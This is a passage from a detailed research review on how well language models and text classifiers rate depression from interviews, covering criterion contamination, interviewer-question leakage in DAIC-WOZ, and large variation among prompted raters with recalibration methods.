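Li, Hussain and colleagues, in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, call a test a "Mirror" evaluation when the text being scored comes from the same questions as the score it is compared with. LlaMADRS is one of their examples. In another, Weisenburger and colleagues (2024) had 393 adults answer the PHQ-9 questions in their own words, and an algorithm's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the participants' PHQ-9 scores. Correlations are lower for text about other things, such as the 0.37 that Park and colleagues (2015) found between predictions from Facebook status updates and a depression scale. These studies used different people, models and criteria, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the questions. Li, Hussain and colleagues kept the people, models and criterion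 the same and changed only the interview.

The study recruited 110 people at a university. Each person filled in the PHQ-9, then gave a life-history interview modelled on a first appointment with a clinician. It had 31 questions about education and work, relationships, sleep, eating and exercise, health, and coping. A structured depression interview followed immediately, with ten yes-or-no questions about the past two weeks. Nine were about the DSM-5 symptoms, and one was about whether the symptoms caused distress or difficulties. The interview score is the number of yes answers.

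Three models read each transcript and answered the ten questions one at a time. The prompt called for evidence from the last two weeks and an answer of "no" for any symptom the transcript never mentioned. For the comparison with the PHQ-9, the models received that questionnaire's nine items and answer options instead.

| Model | Transcript | Correlation with interview score | Precision per item | Recall per item | Correlation with PHQ-9 |
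|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | depression interview | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | life history | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | depression interview | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | life history | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | depression interview | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | life history | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The students answered yes to an average of 1.83 of the ten questions, or about 200 times in total. The precision and recall in the table imply that GPT-4 Turbo found about 80 of those 200 in the life histories and marked nearly 140 more that the students had not reported. It got 79% of all 1,100 answers right from the life histories, while answering "no" every time would have got about 82% right. It got 97% right from the depression interviews.

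The totals from the life histories were much better than the separate labels. A correlation of 0.57 means that students with more symptoms tended to get more yes answers from GPT-4 Turbo, even if it often picked the wrong symptoms. LMIQ's answers probably also worked as signs of general distress.

The depression interview lost its advantage when measured against the PHQ-9. With 108 questionnaires, a correlation of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.53 and 0.55 are effectively the same. Rank correlations, which give less weight to a few people with very high scores, were still higher for the depression interview with all three models, including GPT-4 Turbo (0.61 versus 0.55) and Llama (0.58 versus 0.47).

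### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is, for example whether two people scoring the same interview give the same scores, and validity is whether the scores measure depression. Li, Hussain and colleagues classify the 0.90 as reliability because GPT-4 Turbo was in effect a second scorer of the interview. Human scorers also agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.93 per question. The 0.90 shows that a model can score answers to direct questions almost as consistently as a trained person. It does not show that the model would recognise depression in a conversation where nobody asks those questions.

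The 0.57 is an estimate of validity, because the text and the score come from different interviews. In psychology, two self-report scales for the same trait usually correlate above 0.50, and measures that use different methods often reach only 0.30. By that standard 0.57 is high, although it is low compared with 0.90.

The PHQ-9 comparison needs some care, because the PHQ-9 itself had a correlation of only 0.58 with the interview score. A model that reproduced every interview score perfectly would therefore also reach 0.58. If a model's ratings were related to the PHQ-9 only through the interview score, the expected correlation would be the product of the two:

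- depression interview: 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52 (observed: 0.53)
- life history: 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 (observed: 0.55)

This is approximate because the models rated the PHQ-9 items for this comparison. It suggests that the depression-interview ratings did about as well against the PHQ-9 as the interview score allowed. The life-history ratings did much better than expected, so they probably picked up something the students reported on the questionnaire but not in ten yes-or-no answers, such as milder distress. The near-tie is therefore stronger evidence for the life-history ratings than against the depression-interview ratings.

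Whether contamination matters depends on what the ratings are for. A drug trial that already pays clinicians to hold MADRS interviews may need a consistent second scorer, and the results from Kebe's and Fodor's teams are the right evidence for that use. A clinic trying to find depression in ordinary consultations needs a test in which the score comes from a source other than the interview. Li, Hussain and colleagues add that asking every diagnostic question for several disorders would often take longer than filling in questionnaires, so the promised time would not be saved. That objection is weaker if software holds the interview, as Deliberate's tool does.

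### Errors and limits in the life-history test

Many of the false alarms in the life histories came from past distress. When students talked about change or getting better, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes marked the old symptom as current, despite the two-week limit in its prompt. It also counted one student's remark about mental illness in the family. When another student described eating a lot on some days and only drinking coffee on others, GPT-4 Turbo marked a change in appetite, which the student did not report in the depression interview.

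Some misses arose because students said different things in the two interviews. One student described healthy eating and said they weren't picky, then reported a change in appetite in the depression interview that followed. The model's "no" was a reasonable label for the first interview, but it counts as an error. Item-level precision and recall therefore understate how well the models labelled what the students talked about.

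The models also gave a confidence rating with each answer. When Li, Hussain and colleagues changed low-confidence yes answers to "no", GPT-4 Turbo's correlation for the life histories rose from 0.57 to 0.64, while its correlation for the depression interviews stayed at 0.90. The gain may be smaller on new data if the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same interviews.

The life-history interview also asked directly about sleep and appetite. When the models gave a source for their answers on these two items, it was a direct question about the symptom 97% of the time, compared with 12% or less for the other eight items. Li, Hussain and colleagues therefore left one item at a time out of the total. The correlation fell by about 0.04 without sleep and hardly changed without appetite. But the students' answers stayed in the transcript, and the models' main source for tiredness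 was a question about sleep quality, so the sleep questions could still influence the result. Deleting that part of the interview would be a stricter test.

The sample also limits the findings. The students were 20 years old on average, none answered yes to more than eight questions, and at least three-quarters scored 8 or lower on the PHQ-9. Few would have met the criteria for major depression, so the study measures how well models count symptoms in mostly healthy students. Correlations are usually higher when severity varies more, as it does among patients in a clinic, but they might not rise equally for the two kinds of interview. Both interviews were in one session, so a student's mood that day could have affected both and raised the life-history correlation.

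### What follow-up questions reveal

The DAIC interviews avoid this kind of contamination because participants filled in the PHQ-8 on their own before they met Ellie, but Ellie's questions can reveal participants' answers. In interview 381, Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression, and the participant says yes. Ellie then asks how long ago, whether the participant still goes to therapy and why they stopped. Ellie would not have asked these questions if the participant had said no, so a classifier that reads only Ellie's side can infer that the participant said yes.

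The inference is correct, but it concerns the wrong period. This participant got the diagnosis at about the age of ten and left therapy as a teenager, whereas the PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks. The hidden operator's choice of question may also reflect their impression of the participant, in which case a classifier that learns from these choices partly copies a human judgement.

Before 2024, reported F1 scores on DAIC-WOZ ranged from 0.60 to 0.84 for text-only systems that read only the participants' turns, and from 0.80 to 0.86 for systems that also read Ellie's. Several developers argued that Ellie's questions gave useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) tested a different explanation in *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the collection. They trained classifiers on either the participants' turns or Ellie's from 107 interviews, and evaluated them on the 35 development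 interviews.

One classifier was a Longformer, a version of BERT for long texts. The other was a graph network, which links words and interviews and learns how strongly each word indicates depression. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and control groups, and the error counts are calculated from those scores.

| Classifier | Text | Macro-F1 | Wrong, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
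| Longformer | participant | 0.72 | 9 |
| Longformer | Ellie | 0.84 | 5 |
| Graph network | participant | 0.85 | 5 |
| Graph network | Ellie | 0.88 | 4 |
| Graph network | positive only if both versions agree | 0.90 | 3 |

Ellie's turns were at least as informative as the participants', although they averaged only 190 words per interview, compared with the participants' 621, and used a vocabulary of only 232 words in the training interviews. Burdisso and colleagues got 0.90 with the combined version by deliberately exploiting the flaw, which was the best text-only result on DAIC-WOZ at the time.

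The two graph networks' results differ by a single interview, so they show only that the two sides of the conversation were about equally useful. A test on halves of the interviews is better evidence for the shortcut. The Longformer scored 0.60 on the first half of Ellie's turns and 0.84 on the second half, which contains most of the questions about past mental health problems. On the participants' turns, its scores for the two halves were closer, at 0.67 and 0.73.

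The graph network also shows which words it associates with depression. These words were scattered over the whole interview in the participants' speech but concentrated in a short stretch after the midpoint in Ellie's. For interview 381, the classifier relied on four of Ellie's questions, which did not include the opening question about a diagnosis. Ellie can ask anyone that question, but only some answers lead to the follow-ups.

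These scores are probably too high for both sides, because Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each classifier and kept the one with the best F1, apparently on the same 35 interviews they report scores for.

### Results from other interview collections

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison in March 2026, in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*. They added E-DAIC and ANDROIDS, an Italian collection of 116 interviews. Clinicians had diagnosed depression in 64 of the Italian participants, and the human interviewers were told to say little. This time they also tested on held-out interviews that had played no part in choosing the settings.

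| Collection | Interviews | Classifier | Participant's turns | Interviewer's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | cross-validation | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | cross-validation | graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | development | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ | development | graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ | test | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ | test | graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |
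| E-DAIC | development | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| E-DAIC | development | graph network | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC | test | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Watawana and colleagues conclude that including the interviewer's turns can inflate results for any classifier. The figures support a weaker claim. Scores were higher with the interviewer's turns in seven of the nine rows, but several of the gaps are only 0.02 to 0.04, and the Longformer did clearly better with the participants' turns on the DAIC-WOZ test. The large gap from 2024 also did not reappear, since a Longformer trained on Ellie's turns now scored 0.73 on the same 35 interviews instead of 0.84.

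The graph network's scores were 0.26 lower on the test interviews than on the development interviews for both sides of the interview. Some of its apparent accuracy therefore came from choosing settings on the development interviews.

But the interviewer's turns shouldn't predict depression if everyone was asked the same questions. A classifier that called everyone "not depressed" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.41 on the DAIC-WOZ test and 0.38 on the E-DAIC test. Classifiers using the interviewer's turns scored higher than that in every test row. Software controlled Ellie in all the E-DAIC test interviews, so an operator's intuition can't explain the macro-F1 of 0.56 there. Software that chooses each question based on the previous answer can also end up asking depressed and non-depressed participants different questions.

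In the DAIC collections, the graph network relied mainly on Ellie's questions about how people cope, whether they still go to therapy and whether it helps. It largely ignored questions about symptoms or why someone had sought help. In ANDROIDS it relied on questions about family, work and the past week. These questions don't obviously follow from an earlier answer about depression, so the scores of 0.97 and 0.98 need another explanation. If the interviewers knew who was a patient, they may have phrased their questions to patients differently, but the study did not test this.

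The transcription method may also have contributed. ANDROIDS has no transcripts and E-DAIC supplies only the participant's side, so Watawana and colleagues treated all the time between the participant's turns as the interviewer's and ran speech recognition on it. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the "interviewer" says "Thanks for watching!", which is probably a speech recognition error caused by silence or noise. If so, long pauses can appear as odd words in the interviewer's text, and a classifier could learn from them. The researchers acknowledge that transcription and speaker errors may have affected the comparison.

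Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, got a very different result for ANDROIDS. They ran the interviewer-only method from Burdisso and colleagues with five-fold cross-validation on DAIC-WOZ, ANDROIDS and EATD, which contains short recordings of 162 Chinese students who each answered three randomly chosen questions. The method had an F1 of 0.84 on DAIC-WOZ, 0.59 on ANDROIDS and 0.55 on EATD. Its AUC on ANDROIDS was 0.64, not far above chance.

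The two studies used different transcripts and settings and may have calculated F1 differently, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.59 and 0.97 on the same 116 people. Until someone resolves the conflict, the evidence for a leak is strongest for DAIC-WOZ, where the second half of Ellie's questions predicted depression much better than the first half because of the follow-up questions.

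### Removing the interviewer's turns

The simplest remedy is to train and test only on what the participant said, as Watawana and colleagues suggest. Zhang and Poellabauer measured what this costs. Their own system reads the questions and the participant's words and also uses the sound of the participant's voice. Without the questions, its F1 changed as follows:

| Collection | With questions | Without questions |
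|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| ANDROIDS | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| EATD | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The loss is smallest on EATD, where the questions were random and could reveal little. The ANDROIDS figures are hard to interpret because Zhang and Poellabauer define F1 for the depressed group, and labelling all 116 people depressed would already give an F1 of about 0.71.

The 0.12 lost on DAIC-WOZ comes partly from removing the shortcut, which a sound test should exclude, and partly from removing context that any reader would need. For example, "Not for years" is reassuring if the question was about suicidal thoughts and worrying if it was about enjoying a hobby. The published figures don't show how much of the loss comes from each source.

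Removing Ellie's turns from the DAIC-WOZ transcripts doesn't remove the effect of Ellie's questions. A participant who talks for several minutes about an old diagnosis does so because Ellie asked, and the answer reveals as much as the question did. A participant-only score therefore still depends partly on which participants Ellie questioned further.

Zhang and Poellabauer tried to keep the questions but hide their type. GPT-style models first sorted each question into one of seven types, such as open-ended, supportive or probing for specifics. A second classifier predicted the type from the main model's internal representation of each exchange, and they trained the main model to make these predictions fail. The F1 on DAIC-WOZ was 0.82 with this training, against 0.89 for a version that kept the question types but did not try to hide them. The training did not lower F1 on ANDROIDS or EATD.

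The 0.07 difference probably overstates the effect of hiding the question types. The version that scored 0.89 still had to predict the types during training, which may have taught it to rely on them. A version without the question types scored 0.83, and by that comparison hiding them lowered the score by about 0.01. Zhang and Poellabauer argue that their method generalises better, and their system did reach 0.72 on ANDROIDS after training only on DAIC-WOZ. But they tested only the full system this way, so the result doesn't show that hiding the question types helped.

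### The risk for two-stage methods

The classifiers in these studies learned the shortcut from labelled interviews. A language model that only follows a prompt has no such training, and Lin found that prompted raters who saw only the interviewer's speech had a median AUC of 0.59, slightly above chance. But the second stage, a regression on the model's ratings, does learn from labels. If the model rates depressed mood higher after reading a question about therapy, the regression can give that rating extra weight because it predicts PHQ-8 scores in these interviews.

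Some of the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' 23-rating method may come from Ellie's questions, because Llama read Ellie's turns as well as the participant's. The similar error on the newer interviews doesn't rule this out, because the software that ran them also asked follow-up questions. Asking Llama the same 23 questions about the participant's turns alone, and then about Ellie's alone, would show how much each contributes.

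In clinician-rated interviews, the two problems can combine. A clinician will ask about plans and means only if they suspect that the patient is suicidal. These follow-up questions reveal the clinician's assessment, which is the score the model has to predict. The studies on MADRS interviews could measure this by giving their models only the clinician's questions and checking how much of the agreement remains.

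## 880 versions of a rater on the same interviews

Most of the studies so far tested one or a few versions of a language-model rater. The researchers chose a model, a wording for the request, and digits or letters for the answers, then reported how accurate the ratings were. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin kept the interviews fixed and varied these choices systematically to find out how often defensible versions would make opposite decisions about the same person.

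### The design

Lin used 11 open models from six developers, with between 1 and 21 billion parameters, and combined each one with the following choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Wording | fill in the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf; rate as an experienced psychiatrist; rate only what the participant explicitly reports and treat other symptoms as absent; answer as the participant; use every cue, including tone |
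| Transcript | the participant's speech; the whole conversation |
| What to rate | eight symptoms, added up; the PHQ-8 total in one go |
| Answer format | digits 0 to 3; letters with A for "not at all"; letters with A for "nearly every day" (totals use digits only) |
| Reading the answer | the most likely option; the expected value |

For each model and transcript version, there are 30 ways to rate the symptoms (5 wordings × 3 formats × 2 ways of reading the answer) and 10 ways to rate the total. That makes 40 × 2 × 11 = 880 combinations, and Lin calls each one a rater.

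Lin read off the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, without having it write any text. Suppose a model gives 10% to a score of 0, 40% to 1, 30% to 2 and 20% to 3. The most likely score is 1, but the expected value is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6. If the model did this for all eight symptoms, the total would be 8 using the most likely scores and 12.8 using the expected values, on opposite sides of the screening threshold of 10. Gaps this large are unusual, and switching between the two methods changed a median of only 4% of decisions.

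Lin registered the hypotheses and finalized the analysis code before comparing any rating with the participants' PHQ-8 scores. The raters first processed the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Lin then ran the same analysis once on the 86 newer interviews, using the 440 raters that need only the participant's speech.

No DAIC-WOZ participant got the same decision from all 880 raters, and half of the raters flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 total was 5. But many of the raters were poor. Their AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, and 39% were below 0.70, so disagreement among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 is more informative. Two of these raters picked at random disagreed on 40% of participants on average, and the figure was also 40% in the newer interviews.

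Raters disagree less when they are selected more strictly. Lin also looked at 44 raters that a clinic might reasonably choose without seeing any results. These used the questionnaire or psychiatrist wording, digits, expected values and added-up symptoms. Two of these raters disagreed about 31% of participants. Among the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, two raters disagreed about 12%. But a clinic would have to collect questionnaire scores first to identify those 75.

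### Splitting the variation in scores

To see what the scores depend on, Lin used generalizability theory, which splits the variation in a set of scores into parts that come from the people and parts that come from the way of measuring them. A small invented example with two models and two people shows the steps:

| | Ana | Ben | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
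| Person's average | 9 | 12 | 10.5 |

- The models' averages are 2.5 points either side of the overall average of 10.5, which gives a variance of 2.5² = 6.25.
- The people's averages are 1.5 points either side of it, which gives 1.5² = 2.25.
- These two effects together predict a score of 10.5 − 2.5 − 1.5 = 6.5 for Ana from model 1. The actual score is 6. All four scores miss their prediction by half a point, which gives 0.25.

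The parts add up to 8.75, the total variance of the four scores. Model choice accounts for 71% of it, the person for 26%, and the interaction between the two for 3%. Both models rate Ben as more depressed than Ana, but at a threshold of 10, model 1 flags only Ben and model 2 flags both.

Lin did the same with five factors at once, for the 330 raters that add up expected symptom scores. Lin also corrected the estimates for the limited number of models, wordings and formats. The last column gives each effect's size as a standard deviation in PHQ-8 points.

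| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% | 2.6 |
| Model combined with answer format | 15.8% | 1.9 |
| Person | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Person combined with model | 8.1% | 1.4 |
| Wording | 7.7% | 1.3 |
| Answer format | 5.9% | 1.2 |
| Model combined with wording | 4.2% | 1.0 |
| Other combinations that involve the person | about 13% | |
| Other combinations that don't | about 5% | |

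Model choice therefore mattered nearly three times as much as stable differences between people. Everything that involves the person adds up to 31%. In the newer interviews, model choice accounted for 26.2% and the person for 13.0%.

The person accounts for a small share of the variance partly because the raters gave different people similar scores. Participants' scores, averaged over raters, had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with roughly 6 for their own PHQ-8 totals, judging by the errors Rosenman and colleagues got from guessing the mean. Weak models that barely separate depressed from non-depressed people reduce the spread in average scores, so a study with only strong models would probably find a larger share for the person. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, model choice still accounted for 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as the person did.

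*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using this theory with language models, separates errors that change the order of the people from errors that shift everyone's score up or down. Lin's figures imply that averaging over 11 models, five wordings, three formats and both transcript versions leaves a variance of about 0.44 from errors that reorder people and 1.58 from errors that shift everyone. The variance between people is 2.44. The reliability of the ranking is therefore 2.44 / (2.44 + 0.44) = 0.85, but the reliability of the scores is only 2.44 / (2.44 + 0.44 + 1.58) = 0.55. For a single rater, which reads only one transcript version, these reliabilities are about 0.34 and 0.11. The overall level of the scores depends on which models are used, even when 11 are averaged.

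### 24 or 80 people flagged at the same AUC

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a rater gives four people scores of 3, 6, 8 and 11, and the last two are depressed. Both score higher than the other two, so the AUC is 1. If the rater flags scores of 10 or higher, it flags one person. A second rater who scores everyone 4 points higher gives 7, 10, 12 and 15. The AUC is still 1, but the second rater flags three people at the same threshold.

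Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B show the same effect. Lin took the version of each model with the median AUC and calculated its results for 100 people like those in DAIC-WOZ, 30 of whom screen positive on the questionnaire.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Flagged, of 100 | 24 | 80 |
| Found, of 30 | 16 | 29 |
| False alarms, of 70 | 8 | 51 |

A clinic choosing between these models by AUC would have no reason to prefer either, but with Qwen it would miss 14 people, and with Mistral it would have to follow up 51 who don't need it. Lin picked this pair because it had the largest gap in the share of people flagged among typical versions with nearly equal AUCs. The usual gap is smaller but still large, with a median of 28 percentage points among pairs of raters whose AUCs were at least 0.70 and within 0.02 of each other.

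Lin measured each rater's offset, the average number of points by which it overestimated the PHQ-8. A simple S-shaped curve fitted to these offsets accounted for 91% of the variation in the share of people flagged. Near the middle of the curve, each extra point of offset added about 13 flagged people per 100, so an offset of about two points is enough to produce the usual gap. The curve fitted well partly because Lin calculated the offset and the share flagged from the same scores, but it fitted the newer interviews almost as well without any adjustment.

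Larger models ranked people better, with a correlation of 0.82 between a model's size and its median AUC, but they weren't more accurate in the share of people they flagged. The largest, gpt-oss-20b, typically flagged 14% of participants, about half the 30% who screened positive on the questionnaire. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were closer, at 24% and 33%.

### How many people, and which ones

Two raters can disagree because one flags more people than the other, or because they flag different people. For raters A and B, with p for the share each one flags,

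disagreement = |p(A) − p(B)| + 2 × min(share flagged only by A, share flagged only by B)

The absolute difference between the numbers of people the raters flag is the smallest number they can disagree about. Suppose A flags 24 people in 100 and B flags 80. If B flags all of A's 24, they disagree about 56 people. If B doesn't flag 3 of A's 24, A alone flags 3 and B alone flags 59, so they disagree about 62, which is 56 + 2 × 3.

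Pairs of raters with AUCs of at least 0.70 disagreed on 40% of people on average. Differences in how many people they flagged accounted for 38 percentage points of this, and differences in which people they flagged accounted for 2.3. On average, the rater that flagged fewer people flagged only about one person per 100 whom the other didn't.

The second part is small mostly because the first part is large, so its size doesn't show that the raters agree about who is most depressed. If a lenient rater flags 95 people in 100, a stricter one can flag at most 5 people the lenient one doesn't, however differently the two rank people. To compare the rankings, Lin had every rater flag the 57 of the 189 participants it scored highest. Two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 then disagreed about 18% of participants, and about 20% in the newer interviews.

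In a group of 100, each rater would list 30 people, and two raters' lists would have 21 names in common, compared with 9 for random lists. The raters clearly measure something in common, but if a service used one of them to fill 30 assessment appointments and then switched to another, nine of the 30 patients would be different.

The two kinds of disagreement affect different people. At the threshold of 10, almost half of all disagreement was about participants with few or no symptoms (PHQ-8 totals of 0 to 4), because lenient raters flagged many of them. When all raters flagged the same number of participants, two raters disagreed about someone in this group only 9% of the time, but they still disagreed 25% of the time about someone with a total of 15 or more.

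### Reversed answer letters and other single changes

Lin also compared pairs of raters that differed in only one choice. The table gives the median share of DAIC-WOZ participants for whom the two raters' decisions differed, first at the threshold of 10 and then with every rater flagging the same number of people.

| Choice changed | Threshold of 10 | Same number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
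| One rating of the total, not eight added up | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms count as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters in reverse order | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Whole conversation, not the participant's speech alone | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist wording | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the letters changes only the labels on the four answers, so that A stands for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". Yet this shifted the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points per model, and by 85 points for one model. For example, if a model tends to answer A whatever the question, reversing the letters turns its low ratings into high ones. The letters also made the rankings worse. For raters that added up symptoms, the median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters. Digits avoid this problem, but the 44 reasonable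 raters all used digits and still disagreed on 31% of participants.

How to score unmentioned symptoms is a clinical decision, and the rule for it lowered the median share flagged by 27 points. The effect is this large because interviews leave a lot unsaid. *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to check whether each E-DAIC transcript contained enough evidence to judge each PHQ-8 symptom. By its strict definition, only 1.9% of the participant-symptom pairs did. For the rest, a rater has to make an assumption, which varies with the model and wording.

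When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B again from a compressed file with a different program, a median of 21% of its decisions changed. A clinic that updates its software without checking the effect could therefore change who gets flagged, even if the model's name and the prompt stay the same.

### Internal consistency and accuracy

The ratings were consistent, as researchers often report for language models, with a median Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 across the eight symptom ratings. But a rater's alpha was unrelated to its accuracy, with a correlation between alpha and AUC of 0.02 across raters in DAIC-WOZ and −0.06 in the newer interviews.

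A model can easily have high consistency without being accurate. If it gives each person about the same rating on all eight symptoms, based mostly on how gloomy they sound, its alpha will be close to 1 whether or not gloomy-sounding people are depressed. Among versions of the same model, alpha was somewhat informative (median correlations of 0.51 and 0.34), so it could help someone choose a version of a model they have already picked, but not choose between models.

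Agreement between different wordings was a better sign, with a correlation of 0.71 with AUC. Lin tested a rule that needs no questionnaire scores and picks, for each model, the version whose scores change least when the wording changes. In the newer interviews, the rule's choice beat the model's median version for 9 of the 11 models, as Lin had predicted. However, a fixed default (the questionnaire's own wording, digits, the participant's speech and expected values) did just as well, and the rule beat it for only 5 of the 11 models. A clinic can use rewording to find out that a rater is fragile, but the test is unlikely to find a better rater than a sensible default.

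### Depression and post-traumatic stress

The same participants also filled in the PCL-C, a PTSD checklist, so Lin could test whether the ratings were specific to depression. Only 4% of raters had a significantly higher correlation with the PHQ-8 than with the PCL-C. This is limited evidence that the ratings weren't specific, because the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.84 in this group, so even a perfect depression rater would have correlated with both.

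Among people below the PHQ-8 threshold with equal PHQ-8 scores, raters more often flagged those with more PTSD symptoms (partial correlation 0.36, and 0.23 in the newer interviews) and those who talked more (0.25, and 0.26 in the newer interviews). A veteran who talks at length about nightmares and avoiding crowds could therefore screen positive for depression because of PTSD, or because long answers contain more that sounds like a symptom.

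Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, found better separation with a larger model. GPT-5 estimated PTSD severity from interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. Its estimates identified people with a PTSD diagnosis in their health records with an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a depression diagnosis and 0.64 for anxiety. In the 705 people with the necessary data, the estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with the PTSD checklist and 0.38 with a scale of general negative mood. These results show that language models can pick up more than general distress. However, the gap between 0.75 and 0.69 is modest, and the model was estimating PTSD, so the study doesn't show that a depression rating would be equally specific.

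In the companion study, *COMPASS 2.0*, Lin asked where the relationships between symptoms in such ratings come from. Researchers sometimes use language-model scores to map which symptoms occur together. Lin made such a map for the 25 items of the PHQ-8 and PCL-C, using small embedding models to measure how similar each participant's answers were to the text of each item. Lin then calculated how strongly the scores for each pair of items correlated across participants.

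Two items with similar wording match the same speech, whatever the participants feel. For example, both questionnaires ask about trouble falling or staying asleep, and the two item texts have a similarity of 0.90, so anyone who talks about sleep scores high on both. With one of the embedding models, the resulting map correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the item texts and at only 0.42 with the map from participants' questionnaire answers. After Lin adjusted for wording, the 0.42 fell to 0.03. In the newer interviews, the same correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.13.

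Lin then gave each participant's questionnaire answers to somebody else. The agreement between the two maps stayed the same, because a map records how items go together across the whole group, not who gave which answers. The correlation between the speech-based PHQ-8 scores and the questionnaire totals fell from 0.54 to around zero. A symptom map that matches published research is therefore no evidence that a method rates individuals correctly. Only a person-by-person comparison can provide that evidence.

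Participants' answers were short, with a median of 12 words in DAIC-WOZ, and the models in *COMPASS 2.0* were much smaller than the raters in the main study. In Lin's simulations, the main test would have detected a moderately strong symptom structure beyond wording only 15% of the time, so the study can't rule out such a structure.

### Recalibration with 40 participants

Since offsets cause most of the disagreement, a clinic could correct them with a small number of questionnaires. To test this, Lin picked 40 DAIC-WOZ participants at random and kept the raters that had an AUC of at least 0.70 on those 40 (538 raters on average). Lin then used the 40 PHQ-8 scores to correct each rater, and tested the raters on the other 149 participants. Lin repeated this 200 times and compared several corrections. The table gives average disagreement and accuracy, and the median rater's sensitivity and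 specificity.

| Correction | Disagreement | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Cut-off that flags the same share as the questionnaire | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Linear regression on the rating | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Cut-off that keeps at least 80% of positives | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the share of positives halved the disagreement and raised accuracy from 61% to 75%. In the newer interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. Using 80 labelled participants instead of 40 didn't reduce the disagreement further.

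About 30% of participants screen positive, so a rater that flagged nobody would be correct for about 70% of them, and any two such raters would always agree. An accuracy of 75% is therefore only a little better than flagging nobody, and lower disagreement can simply mean that the raters flag fewer people. Linear regression had the lowest disagreement in the table and also missed the most cases.

Regression misses cases because it draws predictions towards the average. Suppose PHQ-8 totals average 7 with a standard deviation of 6, and a rating has a correlation of 0.6 with them. Someone rated one standard deviation above average gets a prediction of 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.6. To get a prediction of 10, a person must be rated at least 0.83 standard deviations above average. If ratings and totals both follow a normal distribution, about 20% of people are rated that high, but about 31% have totals of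 10 or more. A regression that minimises the error in points will therefore flag too few people unless someone also lowers the cut-off.

Corrections also don't always carry over to a new setting. When Lin subtracted the DAIC-WOZ offsets from ratings of the newer interviews, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who screened positive. Cut-offs chosen to match the share of positives in DAIC-WOZ worked better and flagged 37%.

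Combining raters is another option. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medicine, groups of models that abstain from unclear cases give fewer conflicting predictions. Lin found that a majority vote of corrected raters classified 78% of participants correctly, against 75% for a single rater. When the vote counted only if at least 80% of raters agreed, it covered 71% of participants and was 86% accurate. But nearly half of the people who screened positive (21 of 45) were left undecided, compared with 22 of the 104 others, so someone would still have to assess many of the people the service was meant to find.

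Voting has limited benefit because models make similar mistakes. When each rater flagged the same number of people as the questionnaire did, raters disagreed with the questionnaire on 24% of participants, more than they disagreed with one another. In a related test, Xu and colleagues found that a panel of five language-model judges contained about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

### What a downstream model can repair

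Lin's linear regression had only one input, the rater's score, and it preserved the rater's ranking in all but 14 of 107,540 cases. It can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't correct the ranking. Suppose rater A gives Ana, Ben and Cal totals of 12, 15 and 18, and rater B gives them 2, 8 and 5. At a threshold of 10, A flags all three and B flags nobody. If 40 questionnaires show that A is 7 points too high and B is 3 points too low, the corrected totals are 5, 8 and 11 for A and 5, 11 and 8 for B. A now flags only Cal, and B flags only Ben.

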